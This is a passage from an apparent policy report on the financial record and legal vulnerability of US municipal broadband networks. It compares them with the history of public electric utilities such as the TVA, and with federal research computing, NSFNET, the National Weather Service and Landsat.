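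House Bill 129 exempted Wilson's Greenlight network from most of its rules in 2011 but confined it to a set boundary. In 2016, after the FCC overrode the state's limits, Wilson extended fibre beyond it to Pinetops, a small town in the neighbouring county. A few months later the Sixth Circuit restored the limits, and the service became unlawful. Wilson's council first voted to disconnect the town, then kept the service running without charge while it looked for a remedy. In 2017 the legislature let Wilson keep serving Pinetops, but only until a private company offered fibre to homes there.

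Salisbury had the same exemption, but Yoo and colleagues calculate that by 2019 its network was $24.5 million short of covering its costs and had drawn on tax money.

Residents of Lafayette, Louisiana, approved a public broadband network in a 2005 referendum, but lawsuits, including one by the telephone company BellSouth, delayed the bonds until the state's supreme court ruled for the city in 2007. The city's utility system then borrowed $125 million and began connecting customers in 2009. By 2016 the network, LUS Fiber, had 17,686 customers instead of the planned 29,555, and over ten years it earned $186 million instead of the planned $367 million. It survived with loans from other city funds and spent less than half of what it had planned on operations.

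### Provo, Burlington and Sun Prairie

Because Utah law steered cities away from selling service themselves, Provo leased its network's lines to private companies, which kept part of what customers paid. ITIF reports that the network lost $8 million within a few years, and that by 2011 the city was adding $5.35 a month to residents' power bills to repay the bonds. When Google took over the network in 2013, the city kept the debt. Provo's electric utility made the monthly charge easy to collect but did not bring the network enough customers.

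Burlington, Vermont, financed its network with a $33.5 million lease in 2005. Mitchell has blamed its failure on poor marketing, underpricing, and overstaffing. The network had its own accounts, but its cash was held in the city's pooled cash account. When the network ran short, the mayor moved $16.9 million from the pool without the council's approval, Longe writes. *Credit Ratings have GONe Down* (Kampis, 2023) describes how Moody's cut Burlington's credit rating in March 2010, citing that use of the account. The city stopped repaying its lender, reached a settlement, and sold the network in 2019 for $30.8 million. It recovered only about $6.4 million of the diverted money.

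Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, lost much less because its network was much smaller. Its utility launched a fibre network in 1999, but by 2016 it had only 513 household and 47 business customers and about $2.7 million of debt. *Lessons from Sun Prairie Utilities* (Roberts, 2025) estimates that reaching the whole city would cost $25 million to $30 million. The council instead sold the network to the private company TDS for $2.88 million, which cleared the debt. TDS has since spent more than $15 million and finished the citywide network. Roberts, a law student, rightly counts the case as a failure of public ownership, but residents got fibre without a large bill for the old network.

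### UTOPIA

The Utah Telecommunication Open Infrastructure Agency (UTOPIA), a joint agency of several cities, runs an open-access wholesale network. It borrowed $185 million, and Yoo and colleagues put its shortfall in 2019 at $159.3 million, growing by $14.4 million a year. Mitchell, who supports municipal networks, accepts that the agency could not pay its debt from revenue and that member cities paid it from other sources, including sales taxes.

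UTOPIA nevertheless kept building, adding three cities and 26,000 homes in 2021, according to Community Networks' *In Our View*. The cities' payments kept the network public through losses that might otherwise have forced a sale, so its survival is not evidence that the original investment paid for itself.

### The financial reviews

Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and two co-authors carried out the most systematic review. They identified 88 municipal fibre projects operating in 2011 and kept the fifteen that had published separate accounts for their whole life, up to 2019 or their closure. They then applied three tests:

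- **Short-run cash:** whether a network's cumulative cash flow, including construction and loan payments, ever fell below zero. They excluded money from other city funds and assumed the original loan schedule.
- **Long-run cash:** whether a network was on track to bring that balance to zero or above by the date its first loan was due.
- **Operating value:** whether its cash from operations, discounted for the cost of borrowing, would cover the initial investment by that date.

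None of the fifteen networks passed the first test, two passed the second, and seven passed the third. Three defaulted on their debts, and three cities sold their networks at a loss.

| Network | First financing ($ million) | Cumulative cash by 2019 ($ million) | Long-run cash test | Operating value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattanooga | 280.6 | +68.6 | Pass | Pass |
| Wilson | 31.8 | −4.7 | Pass | Pass |
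| Lafayette | 125.0 | −44.6 | Fail | Pass |
| Provo | 39.5 | −9.8 | Fail | Fail |
| Burlington | 33.5 | −32.1 | Fail | Fail |
| UTOPIA | 185.0 | −159.3 | Fail | Fail |

The first test is very strict. It counts a loan from the electric division as a failure even if the network repays it, so Chattanooga failed despite its later surplus. The result does show that a city should expect to need outside cash in the early years. The second and third tests better indicate whether a network can repay what it cost.

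In the three cities with published forecasts that Yoo and colleagues could check, customer numbers seemed to matter more than construction costs, though three cases are too few to establish the cause. Windom, Minnesota, fell 10 per cent short of its customer target and still exceeded its forecast for operating cash. Lafayette missed its customer target by 40 per cent and Monticello, Minnesota, by 42 per cent, and both fell far short of their cash forecasts. Monticello also earned about half the revenue per customer that it had planned, as would be expected in a price war with an incumbent.

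An earlier version of the study drew strong criticism. It covered twenty networks from 2010 to 2014 and found that eleven had negative cash flow. Its claim that Chattanooga, Lafayette and Wilson faced large final loan payments soon had to be corrected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Two Municipal Broadband Groups Criticize Data and Analysis in U. Penn Paper* (2017). Mitchell objected that eleven of the twenty networks were unfinished or had been in business for three years or less. Connecting each new customer costs about $1,000, so a fast-growing network can show weaker cash flow than a slow-growing one. Chattanooga spent nearly $60 million adding about 60,000 customers in the period. The later study largely meets this objection because it follows each network for at least ten years or until it closed.

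Mitchell's other objection, that the study leaves out benefits to the community, still applies. He describes a trucking company near Windom that considered moving jobs out of the state until the city's network connected it. A study that EPB paid for attributes $5.3 billion in benefits to Chattanooga's fibre and automated grid, including $631 million from avoided power cuts, according to Community Networks' *Chattanooga’s Municipal Fiber Network Has Delivered $5.3 Billion in Community Benefits*. That total may be unreliable, because the same study's job figure rests on a misreading. Still, some benefits, such as fewer power cuts, are real but would never appear in a fibre business's accounts. Yoo and colleagues reply that a city must repay its debt whatever the wider benefits, which is the stronger point when the question is whether a network survives.

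Tennessee's records are a useful check because they cover every municipal system in the state. Of the 22 local governments that have launched a broadband service there since 1999, 21 were still running one in June 2025, and Covington had sold its system in 2007. Sixteen of the 21 ended the 2025 financial year with a surplus, and four of the five that lost money had completed their first full year of operation in 2023 or later. Jackson, Morristown, Pulaski and Tullahoma all had surpluses, although Yoo and colleagues had found that they would never break even at their recent rate of cash flow. Both findings can be true because the comptroller's surplus figures do not subtract repayments of loan principal, but these networks were not close to collapse.

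Longe's claim that most municipal networks fail is therefore too strong. It does not fit Tennessee's record, and only three of the fifteen cities in Yoo's sample had sold their networks. Longe argues more persuasively that officials may keep subsidising a failing network because closing it would be embarrassing. Burlington's hidden transfers fit that account, and UTOPIA may too. Longe recommends Florida's rules, which require a city whose network misses the four-year target to hold a hearing on whether to continue, sell, find a partner or close. He would also require exempt networks to pass a regular review, so permanent exemptions like Wilson's would become conditional.

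### How the ownership structures compare

The four main threats to a public network are a state ban, a budget cut, a lawsuit by a competitor, and a forced sale when the network cannot pay its debts. The ratings below are judgements based on these cases and on the state laws described earlier.

| Structure | State ban | Budget cut | Lawsuit | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City electric utility | Some protection | Strong | Little | Strong |
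| Separate enterprise fund | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Joint authority of several towns | Little | Strong | Little | Some |
| Open-access wholesale network | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Cooperative | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Private partner on public conduit | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong |

Cities are best protected from state bans if they only lease out conduit, or empty pipe, because they then provide no communications service. Lincoln does this under Nebraska's ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation opposes most municipal networks but also opposes outright bans, and would have cities supply only conduit or unlit fibre where possible. Utah allows wholesale municipal networks, but Nebraska does not. Legislatures often let electric utilities offer broadband, as Tennessee's does, but can restrict the utilities to their own service territory.

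A cooperative belongs to its customers, so a state cannot treat it as part of the state's own government. It may also have a better claim than a city to federal protection against state limits on telephone service, since *Nixon* concerned only public bodies. States can still restrict cooperatives by statute, and some have. The *2025 Broadband Annual Report* (2026) from NRECA, the electric cooperatives' trade association, counts 128 participants in the association's broadband programme, with nearly one million subscribers.

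An electric utility can help protect a network from budget cuts because its steady income does not pass through the city's annual budget. A joint authority also protects a network from a single hostile council, but its finances depend on how it is funded. UTOPIA's cities pledged tax revenue, whereas Vermont's communications union districts, which groups of towns form to build networks, cannot draw on their members' taxes. That protects the towns but leaves the districts dependent on grants and borrowing. The *2025 Brighton VT Annual Report* shows that one 72-town district had secured $140 million, or 59 per cent of the money it needed.

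**Lawsuits.** A competitor can claim that a city is subsidising its network unlawfully. An enterprise fund helps the city answer this claim because it records the network's income and costs separately. An electric utility that also runs a network is more exposed because the two businesses share costs, such as the pole in the FCC's example. Separate accounts don't prevent the delay that a lawsuit causes, as Lafayette found.

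Electricity revenue can cover a network's loan payments during a bad period. An enterprise fund alone offers little help, and Yoo and colleagues found that all fifteen cities had started with either an enterprise fund or an independent authority. Ten did not pledge their taxing power to lenders, but three of those ten still used general city money to support their networks. Officials may pay more than a city is legally liable for if they fear that a default will damage its credit.

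Wholesale networks are vulnerable because they share revenue with the private companies that use their lines. The North Florida Broadband Authority built one with a $30.1 million federal grant. In 2013, according to Longe, it was spending more than $250,000 a month and earning $11,000. Ammon, Idaho, moved much of the risk to the people who wanted the service. Groups of property owners agree to pay $3,200 to $3,600 each for construction, either at once or through a bond attached to their properties. The city still spent $905,000 on the network in 2019 and received $161,500 in revenue, according to ITIF.

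Cities can combine these structures. In Holland, Michigan, the city's electric utility has begun connecting customers to an open-access network after more than a decade of study and resistance from incumbents, according to Community Networks' *Holland, Michigan’s Long-Awaited Community Fiber Network Goes Live* (2026). The utility can give the network more time than Provo's had, but the network still has to share revenue with private providers.

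### The networks missing from the record

Supporters have documented the successes in detail, while opponents have concentrated on failures. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance has published case studies of Wilson, and EPB paid for the study of its own benefits. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance published thirty short case studies without explaining how it chose them, and Institute for Local Self-Reliance (2020) accepted only eight of the thirty as failures. Neither side's studies can show how often municipal networks fail.

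Yoo's sample has a clear inclusion rule, but it is not typical either. Its cities are larger and denser than most with municipal fibre, which Yoo and colleagues think makes the results slightly too favourable. Private companies already served all fifteen, so the sample provides little evidence about networks in places with no other provider. Fourteen of the fifteen were in states that restricted municipal broadband during the period: Tennessee, Utah, Minnesota, North Carolina, Louisiana and Florida. Some of these states require separate accounts, which may be why their networks had the records the study needed. Utah's poor results reflect both a law that kept cities out of retail service and the cities' own decisions.

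Cities that a ban stopped before they built anything have no customers, accounts or debts to study, which also affects the comparison between structures. Tennessee's good record, for example, covers only cities with electric systems, so it cannot show how other cities would have done. It also leaves out four local governments that submitted plans to the comptroller but did not go ahead, some of which might have built the weakest networks.

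## The record of publicly owned electricity

City electric utilities run many of the more durable municipal broadband networks. Cities began building power plants in the 1880s, and about 2,000 own an electric utility today. Private companies have fought public ownership for a century with publicity, lawsuits and ballot campaigns, so electricity is the longest test of how public providers fare against incumbents. Few places have two electric companies competing for the same households, so a city electric utility usually replaces the private company in its territory, whereas a municipal broadband network sells alongside one.

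### The publicity campaign of the 1920s

The number of city electric systems peaked at around 3,000 in the early 1920s and fell by hundreds by the end of the decade. Holding companies, which owned shares in many local utilities, bought small plants. Large power stations had also become much cheaper to run than a small town's own generator, so many towns had a good financial reason to sell.

The companies also campaigned against public ownership through their trade body, the National Electric Light Association. According to DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023), it represented more than 500 of the largest private utilities, which produced over 90 per cent of the country's electricity. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book DeSmog draws on, rank the campaign among the largest propaganda efforts in American history.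 Its targets included schools, where, according to Time's *Indoctrination of Youth*, companies altered a paragraph in a widely used textbook or quietly sent cheques to teachers who praised private ownership and called state ownership "Bolshevism".

In 1928 the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the industry. According to the FTC's own history, several progressive senators had wanted the Senate to hold the hearings itself because they doubted the commission was up to the job. The inquiry lasted seven years and filled 96 volumes. In May 1931 alone, the New York Times ran five front-page headlines about ties between utilities and newspapers.

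The FTC's evidence was unusually direct because most of its material on publicity came from the utility associations and their state committees. The first twenty volumes cover this material. In 1934 the FTC sent the Senate a separate summary of the industry's efforts "to influence public opinion". Nothing comparable exists for municipal broadband, so researchers have had to infer influence from campaign contributions and similarities between bills.

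The inquiry then turned to finance. By June 1935 the commission had examined 21 holding companies with assets of $4.7 billion and 138 of their subsidiaries, according to the *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1935). The commission found that holding companies had sold securities based on inflated asset values and overcharged their own local utilities for services. Time's *Power Probe* called this phase more politically explosive because it involved the public's money.

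The FTC says its financial findings helped bring about several laws, including the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which led to the break-up of the largest holding companies. The industry lobbied hard against the bill, and a Senate committee under Hugo Black investigated the companies' funding of the opposition. The Senate passed the bill 56 to 32. The law weakened the companies that had been buying public utilities, though it created no new ones.

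### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the lawsuits

During the First World War, Congress authorised a dam on the Tennessee River in Alabama to power munitions plants and improve navigation. The war ended before Wilson Dam was finished. Senator George Norris of Nebraska spent the 1920s trying to get the government to run it and sell the power. Congress passed his plan twice, but President Coolidge blocked it in 1928 and President Hoover vetoed it in 1931. A larger version became law in May 1933, under a new president and during the Depression.

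The new Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal corporation created to build dams for navigation and flood control and sell the electricity they produced. It sold power wholesale to cities, non-profit cooperatives and factories. Private companies already served much of the region, and they or their investors challenged the programme in three main cases.

The first concerned a contract of January 1934 in which the TVA agreed to buy transmission lines and related property from the Alabama Power Company for $1 million. The lines served about 10,000 customers, a tenth of the company's total. Some of the company's preferred shareholders sued to stop the sale, arguing that the federal government had no constitutional power to enter the electricity business. In *Ashwander v. TVA* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one. The Court reasoned that the Constitution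 allowed the government to build Wilson Dam for defence and navigation, so the electricity generated from its falling water was federal property, which Congress may sell. Alabama Power was the only practical buyer at the dam, but it could not insist that the government sell the power there or waste it. The Court limited its ruling to Wilson Dam and these lines.

In the second case, Alabama Power sued to stop the federal public works programme from helping four Alabama towns build their own distribution systems. The government would give each town 30 or 45 per cent of the cost of labour and materials and lend the rest by buying the town's bonds. The company said this would destroy its business in the towns. In *Alabama Power Co. v. Ickes* (1938), the Court ruled unanimously that the company could not bring the suit. Each town had authority under state law to run an electric system, its voters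 had approved one, and the company's franchise was not exclusive. The company faced a real loss, but Justice George Sutherland called it damage to "something it does not possess", a right to be free from lawful competition. He compared the company to a grocer trying to block a loan to a rival because the lender had no authority to make it.

Nineteen power companies brought the third case, against the whole TVA programme, and fourteen of them took it to the Supreme Court, where they lost 5–2 in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1939). The Court again avoided the constitutional question. It held that neither a corporate charter nor a non-exclusive franchise protects a company from competition. Some state laws required utilities to get a certificate before operating, but these did not help the companies either, because whether to restrict competition between utilities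 is "a matter of state policy" that a legislature can change. Alabama and Tennessee had changed theirs by exempting the TVA from state utility regulation, and Alabama had also expressly allowed its cities to buy TVA power.

The companies lost because they had no exclusive right to their customers and because the states sided with the TVA. In August 1939, a few months after the ruling, the holding company Commonwealth & Southern sold its Tennessee business to the TVA and local public utilities for $78.6 million.

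State legislatures in the Tennessee Valley had allowed their cities to compete with private power companies, and the companies could not overturn that permission in court. The states' control over whether their cities may compete helped the cities in this case, but it later defeated them in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League*. Cable and telephone companies had more success lobbying the legislatures than the power companies had in court.

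### What made public power hard to remove

Congress and the states then adopted several arrangements that gave public utilities cheap supplies, secure finance and a protected market.

Federal law requires government dams to offer their power to public bodies and cooperatives before private companies. This "preference" gave customers of a publicly owned utility a benefit they would lose if their city sold the utility. Private companies challenged federal power contracts in court again in the 1950s and lost again. In *Kansas City Power & Light Company v. McKay* (1955), a federal appeals court found that the companies' sole aim was to "eliminate the competition which they fear" and held that this did not entitle them to sue.

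**Federal loans to rural cooperatives.** By the 1920s nearly 70 per cent of farmers in northern Europe had electricity, against fewer than 10 per cent in the United States, according to the RSA, a British charity. It quotes a 1925 statement by General Electric that the purchasing power of 1.9 million farmers was "too low to put them in the potential customer class." In 1935 President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans for power lines to farms. Private companies borrowed little of the money, and farmers formed cooperatives to build the lines themselves. Some private companies responded by running lines to the most profitable farms in a district, so that a cooperative could not cover its costs by serving the rest. These "spite lines", as farmers called them, are an early example of preemptive investment. By the mid-1950s more than nine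 in ten American farms had electricity, and the cooperatives had become a political force in rural states that otherwise elected conservatives.

**Revenue bonds.** A city repays a revenue bond from its utility's income, not from taxes. The four Alabama towns pledged their electric revenue this way. Voters could approve a plant without putting their property taxes at risk, and investors had a reason to want the utility to keep its customers. J. D. Ross, who had long run Seattle's city utility, appealed to investment bankers' interest in the stability of the bonds in a speech, *Public Power* (1936).

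**Service territories.** Most states eventually gave each electric utility, public or private, a defined territory. This prevents duplicate lines and ends most competition between neighbouring utilities. It also protects public utilities from price wars, which can ruin a new broadband network. Chattanooga's EPB has that protection for electricity but not for broadband.

Municipal broadband has regularly used only one of the four arrangements, revenue bonds. Private companies kept campaigning against public power after the New Deal. President Truman complained that they were spending "millions and millions of dollars" on national radio programmes and magazine advertisements, including pages in Life magazine that cost $17,000 each. He was attacking his political opponents, so the total may be exaggerated. The campaign did not reverse what Congress had created.

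### The 1959 limit on the Tennessee Valley Authority

The TVA's main weakness was that it had to ask Congress for money each year. Dams could not meet the region's growing demand for electricity, so the TVA needed funding for coal-fired plants. President Eisenhower, who opposed its expansion, refused to fund a new plant in 1953. In 1955 the TVA asked for authority to issue its own bonds.

In *Hardin v. Kentucky Utilities* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court described what followed. The TVA assured Congress that it wanted only to improve service in its existing area, but many members feared that it would expand once they no longer controlled its budget. Bills that granted only the borrowing power failed. In 1959 Congress passed a law that let the TVA borrow but limited its territory. The TVA could not become a source of power outside the area where it or its distributors had been the primary source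 on 1 July 1957. It could extend up to five miles beyond that area, but the added land could not exceed 2.5 per cent of the existing area or 2,000 square miles, whichever was less. None of the added land could be in a new state, or in a city that already had another supplier.

Under the 1959 law, the TVA gave up expanding its territory and gained a source of money that a hostile president or Congress could not easily cut off. Since then it has paid for its power system mostly from bonds and electricity sales, and it now supplies about 10 million people. In the 1930s private companies could not sue over federal competition, because no law protected them from it. The Court held in *Hardin* that the 1959 law did protect the TVA's private neighbours, so they could sue when it sold power outside its territory.

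The company in that case still lost. It supplied 94 per cent of the power in two small Tennessee towns, Tazewell and New Tazewell, but the TVA supplied 62 per cent of the power in the surrounding county, and the Court accepted the TVA's decision to treat the county as a single area. The company's rates were about two and a half times the TVA's. An electrically heated home might pay $75.53 for a winter month instead of $30.50. Residents had complained for years, and the towns built a municipal system to get the cheaper power. The price gap explains why people outside the TVA's territory wanted to join it and why people inside had a strong reason to defend the TVA. Much of the gap reflected federal hydropower and cheap federal capital, so it is not evidence that public managers were more efficient.

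Wilson's exemption under North Carolina's House Bill 129 was a similar exchange on much worse terms. Wilson got no new source of finance, and private broadband companies could still sell inside its boundary. Congress strengthened the TVA's position in 1992 by largely barring outside suppliers from using the authority's transmission lines to reach customers in its territory.

### Attempts to replace private utilities since 2000

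Most American electricity customers still buy from private companies. A city that wants to replace its private company with a public utility usually has to buy the company's local poles and wires, which the company does not want to sell. Between 2006 and 2016, thirteen communities completed the switch, most with 10,000 people or fewer.

Winter Park, Florida, a city of fewer than 30,000 people, had an unusual advantage: its thirty-year franchise with the private utility gave it the right to buy the system when the agreement expired in 2001. Residents were unhappy about power cuts. The company, by then part of Progress Energy, resisted but could not refuse to sell. Arbitrators set a price of about $42 million before the vote in September 2003, when about 69 per cent of voters approved the bonds to pay for it. The city took over in 2005 and still runs the utility.

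Boulder, Colorado, had neither advantage. In November 2011 its voters narrowly authorised a city utility, mainly because they wanted cleaner electricity than Xcel Energy was supplying. In 2013 they rejected, by about two to one, an Xcel-backed ballot measure that would have limited the city's ability to borrow for the purchase. The city still needed state regulators' permission to separate its grid from Xcel's, and had to go to court to force a sale at a price the court would set. By November 2020, after nearly a decade and more than $20 million in costs, the city still had no utility, and voters ended the attempt by approving a new franchise with Xcel, which gives the city chances to leave early.

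Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility, put Proposition 16 on the state's June 2010 ballot. The measure would have amended the state constitution to require a two-thirds local vote before any local government could start or expand an electricity service with public money. Like the referendum rules in broadband law, it would have left public ownership legal but made it much harder to achieve. The company paid for almost the entire campaign for the measure, but voters rejected it.

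Campaigners in Maine proposed replacing the state's two main private utilities, Central Maine Power and Versant, with a single non-profit called Pine Tree Power, run by a mostly elected board. Governor Janet Mills had vetoed a similar plan that the legislature passed in 2021. The companies told voters that the purchase could cost $13.5 billion. Supporters disputed that figure and predicted that cheaper borrowing would save money in the long run, but nobody could give a firm price because a court would probably have had to set it. Voters rejected the proposal by a wide margin in November 2023. On the same ballot, they approved a measure, backed by Central Maine Power's parent company, that requires a statewide vote before bodies such as Pine Tree Power can borrow more than $1 billion.

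| Vote | Company's side spent | Public power side spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 16, 2010 | About $46 million | About $0.1 million | About 53 per cent against the company's measure |
| Boulder, authorising a city utility, 2011 | About $1 million | About a tenth as much | About 52 per cent in favour |
| Maine, Pine Tree Power, 2023 | About $40 million | About $1 million | About 70 per cent against |

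The companies outspent their opponents in all three campaigns and lost two of them. Voters kept the status quo in California, where they rejected the company's attempt to tighten the existing rules, and in Maine, where they rejected buying out the existing companies at an uncertain cost. Boulder's 2011 vote more closely resembled Colorado's broadband opt-outs, because it let the city pursue a utility without committing it to a price. The spending gap may still have mattered in Maine, where residents had long complained about Central Maine Power's bills and service, but a large purchase at an unknown price would have been hard to sell even with equal spending.

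In 2024, campaigners in San Diego failed to get a proposal to replace San Diego Gas & Electric onto the ballot.

### Are existing utilities harder to remove than new ones are to create?

Several failed proposals to sell public utilities suggest that they are hard to remove once established. President Obama's 2013 budget suggested that the government consider selling the TVA, and Republican senators from Tennessee were among those who objected. President Trump's administration proposed selling the TVA's transmission lines in 2018, and Congress did not agree. In Jacksonville, Florida, the board of the city's utility explored a sale in 2019 but abandoned it within months amid a scandal over a bonus plan that could have enriched the utility's executives. In each case, local customers, workers and officials had something to lose, and their politicians defended the utility regardless of party.

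But some cities have sold their electric systems. Vero Beach, Florida, sold its system to Florida Power & Light for $185 million in 2018. Its rates were higher than the private company's, and many of its customers lived outside the city limits and could not vote for the council that set their rates. Anchorage, Alaska, sold its utility in 2020 to a cooperative rather than an investor-owned company. The hundreds of city systems that disappeared in the 1920s are stronger evidence that having a public utility with customers and staff is not enough to preserve it. Most of those towns had no federal hydropower, federal loans or protected territory. Public ownership became much more secure after the 1930s, when many utilities acquired those benefits.

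Three conditions of the 1930s also make the period a poor guide to what a public project can achieve in ordinary times.

- **The Depression:** Norris's plan for the dam failed under two presidents and succeeded after the economy and several holding companies had collapsed. Voters were angry at the private companies, and any programme that created construction jobs had wide support.
- **Unserved farms:** The cooperatives mostly entered places that private companies had chosen not to serve. They took few existing customers, so they faced less resistance than a city that wanted to replace a working utility.
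- **Federal money:** The Alabama towns received up to 45 per cent of their labour and material costs as a gift. The courts accepted that the towns had chosen freely, but Alabama Power's lawyers quoted the government's own statement that such grants were meant "to induce public bodies" to build. Many of the new city systems would probably not have existed without them.

Federal support still helps new public utilities form. Voters in Jefferson County, Washington, approved a public takeover of their electric service in 2008. The county's public utility district bought the system from Puget Sound Energy for about $103 million in 2013, with a loan from the federal successor to the Rural Electrification Administration. The district then qualified for preference power from federal dams. Boulder had no comparable federal support, and its dispute with Xcel over how to divide the grid lasted longer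 than Jefferson County's whole takeover.

New public electric utilities are also hard to create because they usually have to buy the existing company's lines. Fights over the purchase price held up Boulder and hurt the campaign in Maine. A city can avoid that fight with broadband by laying its own fibre, but it then has to win customers from a company that is still in business.

Public bodies and cooperatives supply essentially all of Nebraska's retail electricity. The system dates from the 1930s and 1940s, and no governor or legislature has dismantled it. Yet the state has the country's strictest ban on municipal broadband, a newer public service.

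## The record of public research computing, networks and data

The federal government has also built computers, networks and satellites for scientists, and it gives weather forecasts to everyone. Private companies often supplied the equipment or sold products based on the data, so they had less reason to resist these projects than power companies had to resist city utilities. Companies have mostly accepted public facilities that serve only researchers and opposed those that serve their own potential customers, though there are exceptions to both patterns.

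### The supercomputer centres

In the early 1980s few American academics could use a supercomputer, and some went abroad or to weapons laboratories to use one. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, responded in 1985 and 1986 by setting up supercomputer centres at Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh, Princeton and San Diego. University researchers apply for computing time and pay nothing for it, and other scientists review the largest requests.

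Universities bid for NSF money to buy and run a particular machine for several years, and must compete again for the next one, so no centre is guaranteed a permanent budget. Princeton's centre lost its funding around 1990. A reorganisation in 1997 ended the NSF's main support for Cornell and Pittsburgh, though Pittsburgh won funding for a new machine in 2000. The centres in Illinois, Pittsburgh and San Diego still serve researchers nationwide, as does a newer one in Texas, and the NAIRR pilot used several of them for AI. The programme has lasted four decades, although two of its original five centres lost their national role.

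Computer makers have good reason to support this system. Bids usually name the company that will build the machine, so Cray, IBM, Dell and the chip makers can win a sale from every round of funding. Students also learn to use a supplier's equipment before they take jobs in industry. The centres take few customers from private companies, because most academics could not pay commercial rates. They also produce software that companies can use. Programmers at the Illinois centre released Mosaic, an early web browser, in 1993. Some of them helped start Netscape, and Microsoft based its first browser on licensed Mosaic code.

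### NSFNET

The NSF also built a network, NSFNET, to connect researchers to the supercomputers. Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran its long-distance lines, or backbone, with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Kahin (1990), drawing on a Harvard workshop, reports in *Commercialization of the Internet Summary Report* that the NSF contributed less than $3 million of the roughly $10 million annual cost and the state of Michigan $1 million. IBM and MCI covered the rest with services.

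The NSF restricted what the backbone could carry. *The NSFNET Backbone Services Acceptable Use Policy*, in the 1992 text posted by Andrew Partan of the network company UUNET, allowed open research and education, including by companies' research arms, and stated that "Use for other purposes is not acceptable."

Private networks had reason to object even to the permitted traffic. The NSF gave regional networks free use of the backbone, and Kahin warned that this discouraged private investment by drawing a fast-growing group of users to a subsidised service. Small companies such as UUNET and Performance Systems International (PSI) had just begun to sell internet connections, and universities were among their most likely customers.

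The sharper dispute concerned the NSF's own contractors, Merit, IBM and MCI, which in September 1990 created a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to run the backbone. The NSF let ANS carry commercial traffic on the same lines if commercial customers paid at least the average cost of serving them. ANS then set up a for-profit subsidiary to sell the service. Its rivals argued that the government contract had given ANS privileged access to the universities on the network. In 1991 PSI, UUNET and CERFnet linked their networks through the Commercial Internet Exchange, where no research rule applied. The NSF's inspector general later judged the agency's decision appropriate, but was less confident in that judgment because the NSF had skipped internal reviews.

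Hardly anyone with influence wanted the government to run a general-purpose network permanently. Federal planners expected in 1989 that industry would take over, and a 1990 Senate bill would have phased out the research network once commercial ones could meet researchers' needs. In *Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992), testimony to a House subcommittee, an NSF official said the government's programme was mainly for research and education. Eric Hood, speaking for an association of regional networks that also included ANS and PSI, asked the NSF to give contracts to at least two competing providers and to keep paying for connections in remote places.

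The NSF set out the handover to private carriers in *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers* (1993). The carriers would exchange traffic at new access points, the NSF would support regional networks during the transition, and a separate high-speed network would serve research. MCI won the contract for the research network. The old backbone closed in April 1995, and private carriers took over its general traffic.

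Universities and states kept their own networks. Merit still connects Michigan's universities, and in 1996 a group of universities founded Internet2, which runs a national research network. In North Carolina, MCNC, a non-profit that the state had helped to found, won about $104 million in federal grants in 2010 to extend its research and education network through rural areas. House Bill 129, which the legislature passed the following year, restricted only cities. MCNC is a useful comparison with Wilson's network because both operated in the same state at the same time. MCNC mainly served universities, schools and hospitals, leased spare fibre to private providers, and did not sell to households.

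### The weather service

The National Weather Service collects observations, runs forecasting models and publishes the results. Private forecasters such as AccuWeather use its data in the products they sell, so the service is both their supplier and their competitor.

From 1991 the service's parent agency had a policy of not competing with private forecasters. A 2003 study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended replacing fixed boundaries with a process for deciding what the service should offer. Ocean Navigator reported that the agency changed its policy in December 2004, promising only to "give due consideration" to private companies' interests.

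In April 2005 Senator Rick Santorum, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to restore the limit. According to the text reproduced by beSpacific, it would have barred the National Weather Service from offering anything, apart from severe weather warnings and forecasts, "that is or could be provided by the private sector". This was broader than Montana's broadband law, whose restriction depends on whether a private company already offers broadband. AccuWeather supported the bill, and ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* reported that Pennsylvania had at least 14 commercial weather companies.

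Santorum argued that private companies could provide routine forecasts at little cost to taxpayers. But the saving would probably have been small, because the service must collect the observations and run the models anyway to issue its warnings, and publishing ordinary forecasts from the same work costs little more. According to Nextgov's *Santorum* (2005), backers also complained that the service sometimes withheld snowfall and hurricane reports. Requiring it to publish its data promptly would have solved that problem without removing its public forecasts.

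People who used or produced the forecasts opposed the bill. Pilots depend on the forecasts, and AOPA's *National Weather Service Duties Act of 2005* described the bill as an apparent attempt by commercial companies to remove a competitor. Emergency radio volunteers objected to paying for information that their taxes had already funded. The service's employees feared lawsuits if they spoke to broadcasters. AVweb's *Making Users Pay* reported that critics also pointed out how much people had relied on the service's website during the recent hurricanes. The industry was divided, and Weather Underground, a private forecasting company, opposed the bill. According to Next TV's *Storm Clouds Over Washington*, both sides conceded that the text was too rigid to pass, and the bill never left committee.

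The arrangement that survived gives companies and the public the same free data, and companies earn money by adding presentation, specialised forecasts and advice. The industry remained influential, and in 2017 President Trump nominated AccuWeather's chief executive, Barry Myers, to run the National Weather Service's parent agency. The Senate never confirmed him. The service has been more vulnerable to budget decisions than to a ban, and it lost several hundred staff in 2025.

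### Landsat

The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. The Reagan administration wanted a private company to take over the programme, and Congress set up the transfer in the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*. The following year EOSAT, a joint venture of the aerospace company Hughes and the electronics company RCA, won the contract to run the satellites and sell their images.

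EOSAT raised the price of an image from hundreds of dollars to as much as $4,400, and many scientists stopped buying. The government remained the main customer and still had to help pay for new satellites. In 1989 operating money nearly ran out, and officials told the company to prepare to switch off the satellites, but emergency funds then arrived.

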